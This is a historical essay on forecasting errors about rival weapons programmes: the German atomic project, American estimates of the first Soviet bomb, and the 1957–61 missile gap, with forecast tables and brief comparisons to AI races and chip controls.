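The historian Paul Lawrence Rose and the journalist Thomas Powers argued about this episode in The New York Review of Books in October 2000. Rose maintained that Heisenberg had made the same faulty calculation in 1940, concluded that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, and therefore never pressed for one. Powers thought Heisenberg had known the right order of magnitude and had exaggerated the difficulty to keep the bomb from Hitler.

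Powers has some good evidence that Heisenberg once had a lower figure. At Farm Hall, Hahn asked him why he used to say 50 kilograms and now said two tons. In June 1942, Heisenberg had also used his hands to show officials that the core would be about the size of a pineapple. This evidence counts against Rose's account, but it does not establish a motive. Powers also has to suppose that Heisenberg was still pretending in a private talk with Hahn after the war, which Bernstein and Cassidy call absurd. Powers also cites a message that a refugee physicist, Fritz Reiche, brought to the United States in April 1941. According to the message, many German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, and Heisenberg was trying to delay the work. An American official could easily have found the news of intensive work more important than the news of Heisenberg's attempts to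 delay it.

The claim that the Germans held back on principle took shape at Farm Hall. Weizsäcker said on 6 August that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. His colleague Erich Bagge called this absurd later that night, and Weizsäcker had suggested a bomb material to the army in 1940. Max von Laue, another of the ten, recalled in 1959 that the group had worked out its version of events over meals, with Weizsäcker leading, and that he had heard no ethical argument. Walker rejects both conspiracy and ignorance of physics as explanations for the lack of a German bomb. In his view, German officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons could not be ready in time, so there was nothing to sabotage. The transcripts cannot settle what each man privately wanted. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) explains that the British transcribed only the parts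 that interested them, reused the discs, and kept nearly all of the transcripts only in English translation.

Walker's account fits the dates best and identifies the optimistic error more precisely. Klaus Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, defends Heisenberg's conduct but agrees that he thought it impracticable for Germany to build a bomb during the war. Gottstein adds that by 1941 Heisenberg thought a bomb was probably beyond Germany's enemies as well. He was right about Germany, at least for a uranium bomb. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge alone cost three times as much as the entire German V-2 rocket programme, and bombers could have reached plants of that size in Germany. But he underestimated the United States, which had a much larger economy and was not being bombed. He could not have worked out how much the Americans were prepared to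 spend even from a correct critical mass.

### What the Allies found out

The British had early evidence that Germany was not rushing to build a bomb. Peierls read the German physics journals in the first years of the war and found leading physicists still publishing on other subjects, which a crash programme would hardly have left them time to do. He and Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, reached a similar conclusion in August 1942. The British also received a detailed report from Paul Rosbaud, a science publisher in Berlin who spied for them. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, adds that three German physicists visiting the Norwegian heavy-water plant in the summer of 1942 told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. It also says that the British did not share what they had learned with the Americans.

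The signs that Germany was behind could have been deception. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told a security officer that a newly published German paper implied the Germans were far behind, but warned that they might be feigning ignorance. Other evidence suggested that they were making progress. After Norwegian commandos and American bombers damaged the heavy-water plant in 1943, the Germans repaired it, which was alarming to anyone who did not know that they wanted the water for a small experimental reactor. Groves later wrote that the Americans had to assume the worst "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary" (quoted in Today I Found Out's *How Close Did the Nazis Actually Come to Building an Atomic Bomb?*).

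He set up the Alsos mission to get that knowledge. Its teams followed the Allied armies through Europe, looking for scientists, documents and uranium. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg and found the papers of several German physicists at the university. Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The capture of the laboratories and scientists in 1945 confirmed this, but Goudsmit was wrong about part of the explanation. He had heard second-hand that the Germans expected a bomb to weigh eight tons, and decided that they had mistaken a reactor for a bomb. Walker thinks the informant had confused the two.

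### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was recalling this about forty years later and does not vouch for the exact words. During 1944 he reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could not be about to finish. Heisenberg had made much the same inference about the Americans from German difficulties. Rotblat's inference was sound because he was reasoning from the progress of the side with more money and factories.

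When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers had produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take the secret to the Soviets. They conceded that the dossier was worthless but made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone, so his colleagues never heard that someone had quit because Germany was no longer building a bomb.

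He later said the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some, he said, expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use it. The government's aims had also been shifting gradually from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project had become so expensive that nobody would have considered stopping it.

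### Was the race a mistake?

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* uses the case to caution people who believe they are in an AI race. It argues that the Allied programme responded to a threat that did not exist and may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The first claim is correct in hindsight, and the second is a plausible guess, since few governments would have spent so much on an unproven weapon in peacetime.

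A person who insures a house that never burns down has not necessarily made a mistake. Let *p* be the chance of a German bomb during the war, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss which an Allied bomb would prevent, and *C* the cost of the programme. The insurance is worth buying if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The Manhattan Project cost about 1 per cent of one year's American output. Suppose a German monopoly on the bomb would have done damage equal to a full year's output, and an American bomb would have prevented half of it. The programme was then worthwhile if the chance of a German monopoly was above 2 per cent. The damage figures are invented, but they show how small a chance could justify the expense.

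In the autumn of 1941, a responsible official could hardly have put the chance below that. Germans had discovered fission, Heisenberg was in Berlin and Leipzig, Germany controlled the world's only large heavy-water plant, and the Maud report had just shown that a bomb was possible. Popp and colleagues, who are scathing about the idea of a Nazi bomb, still think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort in mid-1940. The Allies did not know that Germany had made no such effort. The formula leaves out Belfield's main concern, the danger of bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Anyone who gives that danger enough weight can reject the programme even on the evidence of 1941.

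By 1943 the case for building the bomb as insurance against Germany was weaker. British intelligence could not prove that Germany had no programme, but it was a reason to lower the estimated probability of a German bomb, and pooling it with American intelligence would have taken almost no effort. After the Allies captured German nuclear papers at Strasbourg in late 1944, that probability was close to zero, and insurance against Germany could no longer justify further work. Japan had no serious nuclear programme either, so using the bomb to end the Pacific war needed a separate justification. In July 1945 Szilárd and about seventy other scientists petitioned the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. They wrote that they had begun the work as a defence against Germany.

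## American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years and six weeks, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Most Americans who forecast the date of the Soviet bomb expected this monopoly to last longer, and the official estimate was almost four years too late. This optimistic error concerned only the rival's progress, since the Americans knew when they had finished their own bomb.

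### The forecasts

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed the new president, Harry Truman, on 25 April 1945. *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945) stated that no other nation could build the bomb for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually. Officials disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last.

In the autumn of 1944, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, and his colleague James Conant told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The following June, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that other nations might need three or four years after the bomb's first use to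 overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. That same month, a meeting with industrialists convinced the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, that the American lead in production plants was three to ten years, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but his public estimates varied. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds three different ranges from him in three months of 1945. On 29 November he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, more likely 20, or five to seven with a great deal of help from the United States, England and Switzerland. When the chairman asked whether this was a guess, Groves agreed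 that it was and added that the right figure might be 40 or 50 years, because people who knew some of these countries doubted that their system produced men with the courage to make the necessary mistakes.

Other well-informed people were nearly as hopeful. Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviets needed at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. War on the Rocks reports that Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

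The official forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), part of the CIA and, before 1947, of its predecessor. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these forecasts. In October 1946, ORE's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947, they doubted that the Soviets could have one before 1953 and were "almost certain" that they could not have one before 1951. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which went to Truman in July, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

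The table subtracts the date of the Soviet test from each forecast date and rounds the result to the nearest year, with optimism positive.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3–4 years | −2 to −1 |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | 3–4 years after first use | −1 to 0 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilárd | 6 years | +2 |
| November 1945 | Groves, if the rival had help | 5–7 years | +1 to +3 |
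| November 1945 | Groves, if it worked in secrecy | 15–20 years | +11 to +16 |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | perhaps 2 years | −2 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 5 years | +2 |
| October 1946 | ORE | 1950–1953 | 0 to +4 |
| May 1948 | Compton | at least 4 years | at least +3 |
| July 1948 | CIA, earliest date | mid-1950 | +1 |
| July 1948 | CIA, most probable date | mid-1953 | +4 |
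| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | +1 |

Bush and Conant's forecast of three or four years seems alarmed because they made it nearly a year before the Americans had a bomb. Counted from the first American test in July 1945, it would have been almost right.

The CIA's smaller error is in one way the more serious, because it means the analysts had ruled out a test in 1949.

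### Counting uranium

ORE's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers, but the secret police ran the Soviet plants and by 1948 nothing useful was coming out, so they turned to engineers' methods. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, recalled in a memoir released by the CIA that engineering officers would work out the minimum time for each task and then allow for delays. They knew little about how long such tasks took in the Soviet Union, so they used the American record.

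Uranium seemed to be the one thing American forecasters could measure. It was also a chokepoint, a scarce input whose owner expects to hold rivals back by controlling it, as the American government now tries to do with AI chips. According to Gordin, an Anglo-American purchasing body under Groves controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. The best of this ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. The shortage did slow the Soviets down. But industry had used uranium mainly as a yellow pigment, so nobody had looked for it very hard, and the purchasing body controlled a much smaller share of all the uranium in the ground.

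At the end of 1946, ORE began receiving evidence that the Soviets had more uranium than the geologists thought. A chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. No other industry could have needed so much calcium of that purity. Another report from the plant included shipping papers for three railway wagons bound for a uranium works at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures.

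That much calcium could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts believed the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. Together, these would have lasted less than four years at that rate. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but argued that the reserves could not support a project that large. They concluded that the Soviets had, at best, a very small pilot reactor like Fermi's of December 1942.

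From this the analysts worked out a worst case. The first American test had come 31 months after Fermi's reactor started, so they added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950. The Soviets had actually started their pilot reactor on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the Soviet test. Steury thinks American experience misled the analysts, because the Soviets had spies, German specialists and the certainty that a bomb could work. But the American timetable was remarkably accurate for the period from reactor to test, and the analysts' only mistake there was starting it too late. The match may be partly luck, but they would still have done better to treat their worst case as the most likely one.

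The ore figures were a better guide to how many bombs the Soviets could build than to when they would build the first. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised its forecast of the 1955 Soviet stockpile but did not change its predicted date for the first bomb. If a shortage of ore had been delaying that bomb, the CIA should have moved the date forward.

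### What the estimate left out

By the summer of 1949 the Americans knew much more about the sources of Soviet ore. A State Department note on the joint estimate of 1 July put Soviet supplies at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, more than four-fifths of it from outside the Soviet Union, mainly Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The analysts had also missed deposits in the Urals, which the Soviets were mining by 1946. In 1945 Franck and colleagues had already pointed to the Czech mines and argued that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to have no large deposits of its own.

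The State Department note also explains that military planners used these estimates and wanted to be on the safe side, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The estimate was still optimistic, even though the analysts had tried to err towards alarm. They had proof of a large heavy-water programme, which could not produce a bomb before mid-1951, but had not heard even a rumour of reactor-grade graphite. They also had signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, which the note suggests might have been built before there was anything to extract. But the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* says that the first bomb's plutonium came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals.

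Western intelligence followed the German specialists fairly closely. Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the Nazis, moved east with six colleagues in 1945, and the following year he revealed his location by writing to his former secretary from Elektrostal. The physicist Adolf Krebs went there for a job interview, was allowed home, fled west and reported that Riehl was producing uranium on an industrial scale. ORE's analysts thought the ore shortage cancelled out whatever the Germans could contribute. Steury calls this a mistake, partly because he wrongly believes that Werner Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb. The Germans were useful for making uranium metal, not for designing bombs. Soviet searchers also found more than a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head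 of the Soviet project, thought this had saved a year.

The analysts did not account for espionage. Klaus Fuchs had worked at Los Alamos and given the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which they copied closely. Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents for the National Security Archive, estimates that spying saved them a year or two. In July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest, CIA analysts still thought the Soviets had gained nothing from it. Groves knew more than anyone else about Soviet spying on the project and, in Gordin's view, seems not to have considered it. Yet he told the senators that, starting with only his knowledge and experience, he could repeat the whole job in about two years instead of nearly three, which implies that knowing how to build a bomb would save about a year.

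Espionage can explain only part of the error. Without it, the Soviets might have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, and the CIA's most probable date would still have been two or three years late.

Joseph Stalin's personal backing for the project made more of a difference. He could force workers into the mines, strip factories from eastern Europe and starve civilian industry, all while keeping a huge army. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), the analysts' revised assessment a month after Truman announced the test, began with the "top priority" the project had enjoyed. The analysts already had a hint of this, as the July 1948 memorandum mentioned that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That was evidence of trouble, but also of how closely Stalin was watching. The Soviets were too optimistic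 about their own work as well. A decree of June 1946 had called for a plutonium bomb by 1 January 1948, and they were 20 months late.

### Why the best informed did no better

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to forecast a later Soviet bomb, and so be more wrong. Groves knew how hard the factories had been to build and, unlike most commentators, knew about the uranium monopoly. But these secrets were about the American side. The United States had no agents on Soviet territory, so Groves was judging how fast a ruined economy could repeat his work under normal conditions, which Stalin did not allow. Many physicists gave less weight to factories and more to the science, which they knew their Soviet colleagues could manage. Their forecasts were closer, but partly by luck, because the industrial obstacles Groves worried about were, as Gordin points out, what slowed the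 Soviets most.

The pattern has exceptions. Bush and Conant helped set up the American programme, but their forecast was among the shortest. Vandenberg knew few of its secrets and was too alarmed. Access to secrets probably mattered less than what each forecaster thought was the hardest part of building a bomb.

Forecasters also meant different things by "having a bomb". Some may have meant a first test, and others a stockpile or a bomb that could reach American cities. Gordin thinks they could keep repeating "five years" long after 1945 because few of them said which they meant. ORE's forecasts slipped in the same way for a while. The middle of its range was about five years away in October 1946, and its most probable date was still five years away in July 1948.

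None of the roughly 80 estimates ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Lowenhaupt blamed hubris for the neglect of the Bitterfeld reports. Steury suggests another reason, that analysts with scientific training were uncomfortable with evidence from spies. Geological surveys looked like hard data, although they dated from before the war.

### Detecting the test

The Soviets kept quiet about their test because they did not want to give the Americans a reason to speed up. They did not know that the Americans could detect it.

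On 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch dust from the upper air. Technicians ran a Geiger counter over the filters and found them radioactive. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. More American flights collected more dust, and British aircraft, after a warning from Washington, also found traces. The Navy found debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Chemists then separated the radioactive elements. Fission produces a recognisable mixture, and because the elements in it decay at different rates, the proportions that remain reveal the mixture's age. Meteorologists traced the winds back and placed the explosion between 27 and 29 August, and the debris showed that the bomb had used plutonium.

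Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, reported the radioactivity to Truman on 9 September. His first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to the History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. On 20 September, a panel that included Bush confirmed the finding. The same day, CIA analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to the isolation of the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates from scientific intelligence. Three days later, in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) assured the public that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account.

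Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date the estimate gave for a Soviet bomb. The chairman then read out the date it gave as most probable, mid-1953.

The detection flights had become routine only that spring. If the Soviets had tested a year earlier, Washington might well have believed it still had an atomic monopoly.

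### What the expected monopoly changed

The forecasts were tied to policy views from the start. Bush and Conant used their forecast to argue that the United States should share scientific information through an international body with full rights of inspection, since a secret monopoly would soon end in an arms race. Groves thought the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. He told the senators that the world had at least five to seven years to settle its problems before countries could attack each other with atomic bombs.

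In March 1946 the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and its advisers under David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, including uranium mines. The United States would share its atomic knowledge in stages. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before the controls. The talks had effectively failed by the end of the year.

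The Americans could insist on their terms more easily because they believed their monopoly would last. If they remained the only country with the bomb until 1953 or 1965, they would lose little by waiting for a better offer. The American plan would have required the Soviets, who hoped to have a bomb within two years, to let in inspectors and stop work while the Americans still had bombs.

But a more accurate forecast might not have saved the talks. Holloway argues that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered, and Stalin had made the project a priority well before Baruch spoke. Some American objections had nothing to do with when the Soviets would have a bomb. According to a paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published by the State Department, no realistic system of inspection could prevent a country from making bombs. And Stimson had already argued for an agreement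 without relying on a short forecast. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, from September 1945, he wrote that whether the Russians took four years or twenty mattered much less than whether they would then be willing partners. The monopoly also gave the Americans less leverage than Groves had hoped, and it did not stop the Soviets from blockading Berlin in 1948.

The mistake had a clearer effect on military planning. The test was one of the reasons for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. Burr thinks the bomb also made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South, though the communist victory in China had encouraged him too. Some American estimates had meanwhile gone from optimistic to alarmist. In October 1949, weeks after learning of the test, Air Force intelligence judged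 that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home. But the Soviets still had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951.

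## The missile gap and the underestimates that followed it, 1957–1970

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Nothing could stop one in flight. On 4 October a rocket of the same design launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes Sputnik as a psychological shock to the American public. The United States did not carry out a fully successful test of its own ICBM until November 1958.

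Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, a prospect that became known as the missile gap. In mid-1961, however, the United States had about forty operational ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. A few years later American officials made the opposite mistake. They expected the Soviets to stay behind, but by about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States.

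### The threat to the bombers

In 1957 the American nuclear deterrent consisted mostly of bombers, which the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept in the open on a few dozen bases. Radar could give hours of warning of Soviet bombers, but no American radar could detect an ICBM in time for crews to take off.

The Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), known as the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman, reached President Eisenhower four days after the second Sputnik. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the study had begun in April as one of several on shelters and civil defence. The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to launch a missile attack against which American bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable". It recommended dispersing and sheltering the bombers, having them ready to leave within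 7 to 22 minutes, and increasing the first American force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years and the whole programme $44 billion, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. The panel took its figures for Soviet forces from the intelligence agencies and admitted that the country had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do.

The number of Soviet missiles mattered a great deal. The agencies thought that about half of the early ones would work. If the Soviets aimed three at one base, the chance that at least one would work was

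1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

With 150 missiles, the Soviets could attack 50 bases and expect to hit about 44 of them, but with four missiles they could expect to hit only two. These figures are generous, since the agencies expected half of the missiles to land more than five nautical miles from their targets. A handful of ICBMs could destroy cities, but the Soviets would need a hundred or more to have any hope of disarming the United States.

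Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had studied the bombers' vulnerability for years. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article of January 1959, he argued that deterrence depended on how many American weapons would survive a first strike, not on how many missiles each side had. He was right, but calculating how many would survive still required an estimate of the Soviet force. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes that after 1958 RAND saw only the Air Force's estimates, or still higher ones from the Strategic Air Command (in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap). RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

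### Forecasts and outcomes

A similar scare over bombers had just ended. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past several times at a Moscow air show in 1955. American forecasts rose to 500 or more bombers, until CIA analysts worked out from tail numbers that the factory was building only half as many as the Air Force assumed.

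The first missile forecasts also used the number 500. In December 1957 the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, which set out the agencies' joint view, held that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs two or at most three years after they had their first ten. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a briefing text, put the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962. In August 1958 the US intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* moved it to 1961 or 1962. A footnote explained that the number was arbitrary, meant to give some measure of what the Soviets could produce and deploy, and was not a prediction of how many missiles they would have. Kaplan thinks the number came from the bomber forecast, and that Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" when the bombers failed to appear. The footnote is consistent with his account but does not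 prove it.

The US intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, approved in February 1960, gave yearly forecasts of missiles on launchers, which are harder to provide than missiles alone. In August, the community's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* offered three possible Soviet programmes because the agencies could not agree on one. After another estimate in June 1961, the community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the numbers sharply in September. The table compares these forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts later established for the same dates. The 1957 and 1958 rows count missiles the Soviets could have had.

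| Estimate | Whose view | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | – | 500 at the latest | – |
| August 1958 | All agencies | – | – | 500 by the end of 1962 |
| February 1960 | Majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Director of the CIA | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | about 200 | – | 700 |
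| August 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Launchers in existence** | | **4** | **38** | **91** |

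In June 1961 the majority view in US intelligence was that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, against about forty American ICBMs. That would have put the Soviets 10 to 60 launchers ahead. The United States actually led by 36, so the majority overstated the Soviet position by 46 to 96 launchers, a large alarm error. The Army and the Navy were about right. In September the majority still overestimated the current Soviet force, but its forecast for mid-1963 proved correct.

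Some later accounts give the wrong date for this revision. *Are you really in a race?* places it on 7 June 1961 and, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, says the estimate reported "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also attributes the figure of four to the 1961 estimate. But the majority figure in June was still 50 to 100. A CIA memorandum published by the State Department described that range as "probably too high". The Office of the Historian's *September 1961* dates the memorandum to 6 September. The agencies formally replaced the range with 10 to 25 on 21 September. Analysts arrived at the figure of four later, when they reviewed the whole Soviet programme.

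### Counting what factories could build

The February 1960 forecast shows how the estimates could be so wrong. Its low end was the output of one missile factory, and its high end the output of two. Analysts estimated a factory's output from its floor space and a "learning curve", the rate at which production speeds up as workers gain experience. This method gives roughly the most a factory could make, so it predicts actual production well only if the government wants that many missiles.

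To judge how many missiles the Soviets wanted, the analysts calculated how many it would take to destroy the American bomber bases. This was a sensible way to measure the danger but a poor way to predict Soviet purchases, because it assumed the Soviets were planning such an attack. The results also depended heavily on guesses about the missiles' accuracy and reliability, and by August 1960 the agencies conceded that the results varied too much to support a reliable forecast.

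The Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy very few of their first ICBMs. The missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and it needed a huge launch site. Soviet leaders preferred to wait for a smaller successor. But they kept testing the SS-6 and used it to launch spacecraft, and American analysts took the tests as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely. The CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose history of the episode appears in Bird and Bird, point out that the tests were the strongest evidence available.

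The small number of Soviet tests should have raised more doubt about the forecast. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the Soviets must have tested more than the six ICBMs the agency had detected. In his company's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. This was good reason to doubt that the Soviets could have a hundred missiles ready within a year or two, but Lanphier took it to mean that the CIA had missed some tests. Over the following months, Dulles's staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong. A year later, a panel of missile experts learned that the Soviets had made only 15 tests since its last meeting. It had expected 20 to 30, and decided that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort after all.

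Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that deploying 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had found any trace of such a workforce. In the spring of 1960, an interagency working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range.

How much the lack of evidence meant depended on how thorough the search had been. The CIA had been flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union since 1956, but only 24 flights brought back useful photographs, and Eisenhower had stopped them for sixteen months to avoid provoking Moscow. Large stretches of railway, where the heavy missiles would have to be, remained unphotographed. The Air Force could therefore argue that the missiles were there. Officers at the Strategic Air Command even gave briefings about missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.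 In August 1960 the Army objected that the lack of evidence was itself evidence, and that its colleagues' dismissal of it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

The Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles of its own, gave the highest figures, and the Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This pattern is suspicious, but the Air Force may have believed its figures. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, later insisted in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had offered them in good faith, and he blamed the error on how little anyone knew.

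Few people outside the agencies could see how uncertain the forecasts were. The senators who attacked Eisenhower's defence policy had heard only the Air Force's figures and did not know about the U-2. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, by a former participant in the intelligence work, describes press reports during the 1960 election campaign that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers while the United States supposedly had none. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and won. Eisenhower had doubted it since 1958, when he asked an aide to find out what had become of the Soviet bombers. The aide found that the old estimates had included a second bomber factory that the Soviets never built.

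### Khrushchev's bluff

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the alarm. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and he liked to boast that its factories turned them out like sausages. He had good reason to look strong because he was trying to force the Western powers to accept a new settlement in Berlin. That June a CIA paper accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

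The Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, but they were too optimistic about how long their bluff could last. The bluff depended on the Americans being unable to inspect Soviet territory, but the Soviets had been tracking U-2 flights, and protesting about them, since 1956. On 1 May 1960 they shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk in the far north, where they were in fact building launchers. This ended the flights and must have made the secret look safer. Less than four months later, an American spy satellite returned photographs for the first time.

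Khrushchev left no forecast of how long he expected his bluff to last, so one can only infer his mistake from what he did. He kept boasting without building enough missiles to make the boasts true before the Americans found out. The bluff also helped Americans who wanted a larger missile force, and by the time his second generation of ICBMs was ready, the United States was much further ahead.

### Corona

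Eisenhower had approved Corona, a secret programme of photographic satellites, in February 1958. Each satellite exposed a roll of film and dropped it back to earth in a capsule. The programme first returned pictures on its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960. That one mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined.

The early pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, so analysts had to know what to look for. They learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test range, which the U-2 had already photographed in detail. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, some still under construction.

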